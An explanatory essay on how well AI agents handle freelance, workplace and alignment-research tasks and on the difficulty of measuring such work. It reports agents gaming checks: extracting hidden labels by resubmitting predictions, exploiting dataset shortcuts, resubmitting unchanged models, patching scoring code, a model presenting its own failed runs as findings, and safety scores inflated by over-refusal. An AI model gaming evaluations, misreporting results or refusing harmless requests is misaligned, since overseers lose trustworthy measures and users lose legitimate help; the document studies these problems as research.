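Most paid work has no automatic tests, so the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed, relies on people to judge it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $600 on average. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which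 they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index was released. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure was originally 16.1%, based on only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluation finished. The corrected rate matches 38 successes out of all 240 projects.

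Fable 5's 15.8% should be compared with a score between 50% and 100%, because if the evaluators compared two equally good freelancers, each would match or beat the other at least half the time, but not always. The gap is still large, and some of the faults would be obvious to a client. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude.

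Each agent could use more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticised the work as a demanding client might, and the first revised it until the second agent accepted it or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average project was worth. The actual cost was lower because most projects stayed under budget, but a client would also have had to work out which results were acceptable.

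These results count against treating high scores on checkable tasks as a sign of what AI can do in general. They don't undermine the claim that AI is most dependable on tasks where there is a sound way to check the work, because few of these projects have one.

### Why AI judges are too generous

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge that opens both results in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers used work by four earlier models to adjust the judge's threshold until it accepted about 3% of those models' projects overall, the same rate as human evaluators. They then gave the judge work by newer models.

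| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

For GPT-5.5, the judge accepted 43 of 240 projects and people accepted 15. People therefore rejected at least 28 of the 43 projects the judge accepted, so a client who relied on the judge would have received unacceptable work at least 65% of the time.

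The judge also became less accurate as the work improved. It passed at most about 3% of the bad results on the earlier models' projects, but at least 12% on GPT-5.5's projects. The judge's error rate on one generation of AI models may therefore be much lower than its error rate on the next, whose mistakes are harder to see.

The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the difficulty of judging the work. A proper review means opening the files in professional software, using that software competently and looking for what a client would notice. AI agents still do these things badly. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Anyone who opened the model would see these flaws, but an AI judge that can't reliably operate the software might look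 only at the picture.

High agreement between AI and human graders can hide inflated scores. If those 28 projects were the judge's only mistakes on GPT-5.5's work, it agreed with people 88% of the time and still nearly tripled the model's score. The judge was better at comparing models, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human one. As with benchmarks, though, a client can't tell from a good ranking whether to pay for a particular result.

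### Epoch AI tests its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, but that AI's effect on the economy remained small. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to give AI some of his own tasks, and it failed all of them.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version of this test, with tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, running pilot experiments, analysing data and designing graphics. The models have to find the relevant information and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch grades the results against a list of what it would expect from an employee's work, and a score of 100% means that it would be happy to automate the task.

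In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. These may have been mostly the easier ones, so the models may have done less than 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A report with that mistake could meet most of the requirements and still be misleading.

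A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The difference matters more if work has to meet every requirement. A model that meets each of ten requirements 82% of the time, independently of the others, meets all ten about 14% of the time, compared with about 1% for a model that meets each one 65% of the time.

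Two Claude models analysed a data centre to the standard Epoch expects from a contractor. On research tasks, however, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own results to better work by people, which is another reason to be wary of AI judges.

No model met the standard on any task partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Epoch's staff are also one small group of researchers with their own ideas about good work. But the 17-point difference between the two leading models doesn't depend on where Epoch sets its standard, and no one could have predicted it from the index. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a similar pattern in METR's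 study, with nearly equal test results and very different reviews.

### What would close the gap

Part of the gap consists of requirements that nobody measured, and better instructions should help most with these. Maintainers who want documentation and short, conventional code can say so once and reuse the instructions for every later job. They can also turn many of their conventions into automatic checks that an agent can run while it works. In METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality, which is some evidence that such faults aren't hard to remove.

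METR looked for five kinds of fault in the patches it reviewed in August 2025. Every patch had at least three of them, so fixing only one kind would not have made any patch ready to use.

Sometimes the agent lacks information that the owner takes for granted. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, scatters the necessary information across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can only be found by combining several sources. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. An owner can help by putting the important facts in one place, if she knows which ones the agent will need.

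More information doesn't help a model that can't use it. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and still got a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a simple one. According to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. It is most useful to people who set up the work so that it doesn't have to infer what they want.

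Other failures come from a lack of ability, which doesn't depend much on how long a job takes people. On the Remote Labor Index, the agents' success rates did not fall as projects got longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or testing a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Telling an agent that it misheard one melody won't enable it to hear the next one correctly. Newer models may be able to do this work, given that the best automation rate rose more than sixfold in under eight months.

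Feedback can help with all of these problems, but how much it helps depends on who gives it. The Center for AI Safety found that its AI critic improved the agents' work, so Fable 5's 15.8% already includes that benefit. A critic can only help fix the faults it notices, and an AI critic is likely to miss many of the same ones as an AI judge. A person notices more but has to read the work closely, which the owner hoped to avoid.

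Repairing an AI system's patch may still be worth a developer's time. In its August 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a patch that had passed the tests, and 42 minutes across all patches, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours to do a task from scratch. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code. But when METR measured working time in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer with AI tools than without them.

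## Can research be delegated when its results are scored?

Research seems harder to delegate than freelance work or bug fixes. Models fell short of Epoch AI's standard on research tasks, and Greenblatt's agents made little progress on a research problem even when they had a numerical score to improve. But in 2026 several teams chose research problems with a clear score, gave agents days to work on them, and compared the agents' results with people's. The two most detailed studies come from Anthropic and concern alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

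### Nine agents and one number

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that understand more than they do. Researchers simulate this by training a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker one, the teacher, and seeing how far the student can surpass the teacher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to a team of AI agents. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

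The score is called "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Let $a_{\text{weak}}$ be the teacher's accuracy, $a_{\text{strong}}$ the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $a$ its accuracy after training with only the teacher's help. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

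Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. They proposed their own methods, trained the models, and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, their best method had reached 0.97.

Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its later study, those hours would cost about $17,000, so the agents weren't much cheaper. But they made much more progress for the money, and they took five days instead of seven.

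The agents also needed a little guidance. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their PGR was just under three times that of the human researchers. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

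### What survived a change of data

The server accepted unlimited submissions, so the agents could fit their methods to the test set. To see how much of the success depended on that, the researchers tried two of the best methods on new tasks that involved judging whether maths answers and code were correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods.

The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

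Wen and colleagues also tested one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to find and correct the teacher's mistakes. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The preferences the researchers extracted from Sonnet 4 were too weak for the method, and they suspect they extracted them badly. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that its PGR was 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 remains untested at that scale. One test of one idea is weak evidence about the agents' other methods, but it produced nothing a company could use to improve a production model.

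### Shortcuts nobody foresaw

On the maths task, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the code task, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also grouped programs by which AI model had probably written them and learned which groups were more often right. These methods raise the PGR but don't show anything about how to learn from a weak teacher.

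Agents also extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose. With two possible labels for each question, 1,001 submissions are enough to reveal the labels for 1,000 questions. The agents used this method on the five predictions they were least sure of.

None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same exploits. Anthropic found and disqualified the offending entries. Wen and colleagues had chosen the chat task for the main experiment partly because it was harder to game.

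Held-out data did not reliably expose the shortcuts either. On maths and code, the researchers had included test questions that were harder or came from different sources, but these contained the same patterns, so methods that exploited them still scored well. BAITBENCH could detect when agents used the shortcut because its makers knew about it and removed it from the hidden set. To do the same here, the researchers would have had to know about the shortcuts before the agents found them.

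### Ten failures and several benchmarks

Anthropic's August study had better defences against cheating. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small, openly available models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, and an AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the faulty model for about half an hour and submitted the trained model rather than its predictions, so it couldn't work out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time.

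Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured the share $c_i$ of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the new method closed. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares,

$$\left(c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n\right)^{1/n},$$

or 0 if any benchmark failed to improve. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. If the weak result is 0.1 instead of 0, the geometric mean is 0.43. A method that closes 0.6 on all three scores 0.6 either way. An agent therefore can't make up for a neglected benchmark by doing very well on the others.

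The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. For every fault, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the winner. They therefore ran Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation and another rates the result. The chosen methods made the models safer on almost every fault and conversation length, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

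A higher place in the ranking didn't always mean a safer model. For two faults, Chen and colleagues tested methods from different parts of the ranking with Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the original model scored 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. On deception, the corresponding scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7. With only four methods per fault, the researchers can't rule out that safety improves slowly near the top of the ranking. But the ranking score was clearly better at separating poor methods from decent ones than at identifying the best.

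The ability to follow instructions also fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Any one of the drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten models is hard to explain by chance. The search seems to have used up much of the decline that the rule allowed.

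The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three for its fault, but no detected cheat became the reported method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

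### One benchmark was not enough

Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler score by giving a team of agents only one prompt injection benchmark to improve. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model had become worse. The agents had improved their score, apparently by legitimate means, but the score did not represent resistance to prompt injection.

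The researchers repeated this with three larger teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but almost none of it carried over to the others. A model could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing everything. On StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, while methods that didn't closed 43.1%. One rejected model answered only 6% of the harmless requests.

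Adding more benchmarks doesn't remove the incentive to raise scores in unwanted ways. In a week-long experiment, twelve AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best acceptable result scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers' check for excessive refusals rejected it, along with every other result above 21.6. They had added the check beforehand because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way to make a model look safe. Without it, the agents would have delivered a much less helpful model with more than double the score.

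### Did the agents beat 28 researchers?

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. The participants had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30, which the researchers implemented. For all seven faults, the best agent method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents overtook the human ideas after 6.4 hours on average.

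But the participants only described a method in writing, and they couldn't see its results or revise it. The geometric mean makes this a severe handicap, because a method scores zero if it leaves any one benchmark unimproved or fails an ability test. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero. An agent whose method scored zero could see what had gone wrong and try again half an hour later.

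The agents' result is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 were equally good, a random error in each score with a standard deviation of 3 points would make the highest score about 8 points too high on average. The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. For deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human ideas closed an average of 20%. But the best agent method was only about 20% better than the best human idea, according to Anthropic.

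Chen and colleagues see this less as a direct contest than as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. A different experiment supports that division better. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. However, both groups had access to a survey of published research, and the agents borrowed heavily from it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. Many of the ideas therefore came from people, who had published them years earlier.

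The August study also had more success with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri test of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. This comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it had optimised that same score. The researchers measured only these ten faults and didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

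### Choosing the next experiment

A research agent could succeed just by programming fast and trying many things. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models also choose experiments well. In its eight AI research tasks, the tested model decides what to try and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, runs the experiments. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task served as the standard.

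A model is counted as twice as efficient as an expert if it reaches the same score in half the computing time, such as 20 hours on a graphics processor instead of 40. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured without regard to computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

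The tasks suit this kind of agent because Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to be easy to check, with scoring that usually takes less than ten minutes. On four tasks, they also tested the model when it knew there was a score but not how it was calculated. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the score, so they might also have been slower without it. Still, an older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion.

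The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which is a serious weakness in an agent that picks the best of many noisy scores. The two groups differed less in originality. None of the experts' submissions or the models' 540 submissions contained a component that was new to the literature.

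### Agents that rewrite their own software

An agent's software can itself be scored. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system from the company Weco AI that rewrites the program around a language model but leaves the model unchanged. This program controls what the agent remembers and what it tries next. The system proposes a new version of the program, tests it on a set of programming and machine-learning tasks, and keeps it if its average score is higher than that of any earlier version.

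While it works on a task, the agent sees only a public score. Its grade comes from private data, so a version that only fits the public score better gains nothing. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites of the agent and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which the original tasks did not cover.

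Srikanth and colleagues tested whether seven rounds of selection on a grade had made the agents better at cheating. They had the agents speed up small programs for graphics processors, then inserted these programs into real training code. They counted a case as reward hacking if the measured speedup didn't carry over, so the measure also includes honest work that happened not to transfer. The rate fell from 55% for the first version to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. There were only 38 cases, so the improvement amounts to about nine cases and the difference from the engineers' agent to about three.

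The hidden grade is a plausible explanation for the fall, and in the final version every request to the language model for code also included a reminder that a private test would follow. But the researchers didn't isolate the cause. There is also reason for caution about the grade itself, because one of the changes could have raised it without making the agent any better at research. A scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the system patched its own code to prevent this. The patch was sensible, but it means that the agent's code could affect how the private scoring ran.

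The researchers then asked whether an improved agent would be better at improving agents. They gave that job to a version from the middle of the run and to the engineers' agent, three times each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and the results varied too much to show a difference.

### Do measures become the bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic says only that this could happen. For problems that already have a score, the evidence mostly supports Wen and colleagues. Agents produced and tested ideas cheaply, and starting from a human idea didn't help. Most of the disappointing results came from flaws in the measures, which had exploitable patterns, covered too little or didn't detect a loss of other abilities.

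Such a shift limits how much time agents can save. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent on finding and testing ideas and four on building and checking the measure. Even if agents reduce the six weeks to nothing, the project still takes four weeks, so it is only two and a half times as fast. The speedup may be smaller still, because a measure that was good enough for a few careful researchers may need more work before nine agents spend 800 hours looking for its weaknesses.

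Designing measures may be harder to delegate. METR had models design AI evaluations and found none of them useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that the best model agreed with experts on 60% of pairs of safety proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, the models almost always built a substitute. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly built its substitutes from part of its training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly. Claude Opus 5 more often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained, which is closer to what a good researcher would do.

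The claim is much weaker for research that starts with a question instead of a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models, then asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in Anthropic's August study. They did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

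The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, so the problem wasn't a lack of feedback. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. They needed a better idea of what to do next, although deciding that was supposed to stop being the bottleneck in research.

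Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, so the problems weren't specific to one model or its software. Newer models may do better.

Even a good measure can slow research if it takes too long to apply. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods per fault in two days because training took half an hour and the benchmarks ran quickly. The researchers point out that some failures may appear only after an AI system has been working for days. If each test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need three months to try 150 methods.

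## What if the goal cannot be fully specified or measured?

The wholesaler who wanted a faster ordering program also has to decide which suppliers to keep, and she can't write even a slow test for that decision. An agent can work out which suppliers are cheapest and most punctual. But she also wants suppliers who would help her in a shortage, and she may not know how much that matters to her until one happens.

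*Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate. Either nobody is sure what the goal is, or they know the goal but can't easily tell whether the work achieved it. At least six different problems can make a task fuzzy:

1. Checking costs too much: AI systems can write more code than people can realistically review, and companies often ship it anyway, according to Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*.
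2. The result comes late: a bank finds out whether a borrower was creditworthy long after it has made the loan.
3. Experts disagree: no measurement could settle whether Pluto should count as a planet, so in 2006 astronomers voted on it.
4. The measure can be faked: police can reduce recorded crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them.
5. The aim is plural: an engineer who commented on *Benchmarking Real Work* wants a change to a program to do its job, cope with new traffic, need little maintenance and not wake her partner with an alarm at two in the morning.
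6. The aim becomes clear only during the work: a client may not know which settlement she would accept until the other side makes an offer she hadn't thought of.

The loan, Pluto and the negotiation are examples from Mint's *Shield yourself*, a column about which kinds of human judgement AI is likely to replace last. It points out that lawyers keep going back to their clients for instructions, and an AI negotiator would have to do the same.

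Cost is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. If a job is valuable enough, a company can pay for thousands of careful reviews and train a model on them. So I expect AI to master tasks that are expensive to check long before it masters tasks that can't be checked well at any price.

Delay is harder to deal with, because early evidence can be misleading. In *Terence Tao*, a podcast interview with the mathematician, Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre of the solar system but assumed that the planets move in perfect circles. His model predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older earth-centred model, so a verifier that scored theories by their predictions would have rejected the better one. Patel thinks Copernicus's theory survived through judgement that nobody can yet describe well enough to train an AI on. But judgement also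 fails, as when Kepler was delighted to find that the five regular solids seemed to fit between the orbits of the six known planets, a theory that was wrong.

### Getting what you measure

People struggled with goals that are hard to specify or measure long before AI. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. For example, orphanages were supposed to place children in good homes, but a director's budget and prestige depended partly on how many children lived there, so directors had a reason to make adoption difficult. Kerr blamed such mismatches partly on a fascination with "objective" criteria. He thought simple numerical standards could work in the predictable parts of an organisation but would lead people to neglect the real goal elsewhere.

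Kerr writes about badly chosen rewards, and some of the organisations he describes could have chosen better ones. An orphanage can count adoptions, for instance. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield make a more general argument by comparing an AI system's objective to a contract. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation, but nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation and a court couldn't verify everything that matters.

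Contracts between people work anyway because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and somebody puts a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase, knowing what the employer would say and what a court would probably decide. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no such reason to avoid it. In the case of the wholesaler's missing tax log, an experienced programmer might well have likewise asked whether anyone needed the log. On this view, a longer list of requirements is only a partial solution, and AI systems also need to learn the norms people use to interpret instructions.

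Language models have been trained on a lot of text about vases and tax records, which is some reason for optimism. But knowledge of a norm doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it, as Mowshowitz's complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra suggest.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is more worried about how numbers affect the people who set them. *Value Capture* (2024) describes how people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simple version of those values, usually a number, and come to use that version to make decisions. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and is soon walking in circles at night to reach 10,000 steps.

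This differs from Goodhart's law because the owner may never notice a gap between the score and her goal. If the wholesaler comes to care only about delivery times, an agent that improves them gives her what she now wants, so her satisfaction would be a poor test of whether the number was right. Nguyen objects that a captured person has adopted a standard somebody else designed, often for a large institution's convenience, instead of fitting it to her own life. He doesn't object to every simple measure, and people do sometimes change their values for good reasons.

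In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano extends the worry to a whole society. It is easier to measure whether a system persuaded somebody than whether it helped them learn the truth, and easier to measure wealth on paper than real control over resources. If AI makes people much better at reaching measurable goals but not other goals, the measurable goals will increasingly determine what happens. People would notice some of the damage and improve their measures, but AI systems would then optimise the new measures. Eventually, Christiano fears, nobody would understand the system well enough to correct it.

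His forecast depends on AI staying much better at measurable goals than at hard-to-measure ones for a long time. If it soon becomes nearly as good at the latter, people could use it to pursue what they actually care about. He also assumes that voters, courts and competitors will fail to correct bad measures, though they have sometimes corrected them in the past.

### The price of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an economic version of the same worry. They compare two costs for each task $i$. The cost of automating it is

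$$c_A(i) = \frac{\mathcal{H}_i}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})},$$

where $\mathcal{H}_i$ describes how complex the task is, $K_C$ is computing power, and $A$ and $K_{IP}$ are public and private knowledge. The cost of checking it is

$$c_H(i) = w(S)\cdot\frac{t(i)}{S},$$

where $t$ is the time before the true result becomes known, $S$ is the checker's experience and $w(S)$ is what somebody with that experience earns. (The paper writes $S$ and $t$ with subscripts.)

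Doubling computing power halves the cost of automation but doesn't change the cost of checking. More experienced checkers don't necessarily lower that cost either. An expert with twice the experience of another needs half the time, but if she charges three times as much per hour, her check costs 50% more.

A task is worth automating if $c_A$ is below the human wage, and worth checking if $c_H$ is below what its owner would pay for a check. This gives four combinations:

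| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In the Runaway Risk Zone, a company can save money by using AI without checking the work, while other people bear part of the harm from the AI's mistakes. Catalini and colleagues predict that this zone will grow, and that the economy could end up with enormous output of little real use.

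One proposed measure of the danger is the "measurability gap", which is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This can be misleading. Suppose agents can cheaply do half of all tasks, and people can afford to check only the other half. The gap is zero, even though people can't afford to check anything the agents do. It would be better to measure the Runaway Risk Zone directly, as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply but people can't afford to check.

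The bottleneck is also partly a matter of definition. When a computer takes over a check, the model counts that check as ordinary work, so human "verification" is whatever computers can't yet check. Lean, for example, has made a once slow and expensive kind of checking almost free. The model allows for this, but its formula for the cost of checking has no term for better tools. The prediction that checking will fall further behind therefore depends on how often people develop tools like Lean for other fields.

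Another prediction is that fewer people will have the expertise to check AI's work. People learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over much of the junior work on which they used to learn. Murray reports that research cited in the paper found that employment of younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16%. That is consistent with the prediction, but the fall may have other causes and doesn't show that experts are getting scarcer.

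Sometimes a check is practical, but nobody does it. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) describes an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy court with citations that AI had made up. Looking up a citation takes minutes, but the firm's own review missed the errors and the opposing lawyers found them. Social Europe argues that such checking can use up much of the time AI saves, because the checker needs the knowledge that AI was supposed to replace.

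### Parts, rubrics and preferences

The most direct response to these objections is to divide a vague goal into measurable parts. No single number measures whether a model behaves well, but the agents that Chen and colleagues tested could reduce ten specific faults because each had its own benchmarks. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real misbehaviour. A model could improve on all ten faults and still have others that nobody listed.

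Dividing a goal into parts can also make progress visible. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that the earliest of its 12 models produced attempts so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. Some tasks may therefore seem impossible to check today only because current attempts are so poor. Dividing a goal works best when it consists of several aims that don't interact much. It is less helpful for a novel, which can fail even if every chapter is good.

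A rubric divides a single answer in much the same way. Somebody lists what a good answer should contain, gives each item a weight, and has an AI judge decide which items the answer satisfies. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer satisfies item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the item's weight, a typical score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose a patient describes chest pain, and a rubric gives 5 points for telling her to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about her medicines and 2 for plain language. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance gets 5 of the 10 points, a score of 0.5, which is far too high for advice that might kill her. Telling her to call an ambulance should be a constraint, so that an answer without it scores 0.

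Developers can use rubric scores as rewards in training. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an overview by the investor Wing, reports that the company Scale improved results on HealthBench by up to 31% this way, compared with training on an AI judge's overall rating. HealthBench tests answers in medical conversations and also scores them with rubrics, written by doctors. The gain therefore shows that training on rubrics helps a model satisfy rubrics. This is useful if the doctors listed the right criteria, but they can't list criteria they would discover only after seeing the answers.

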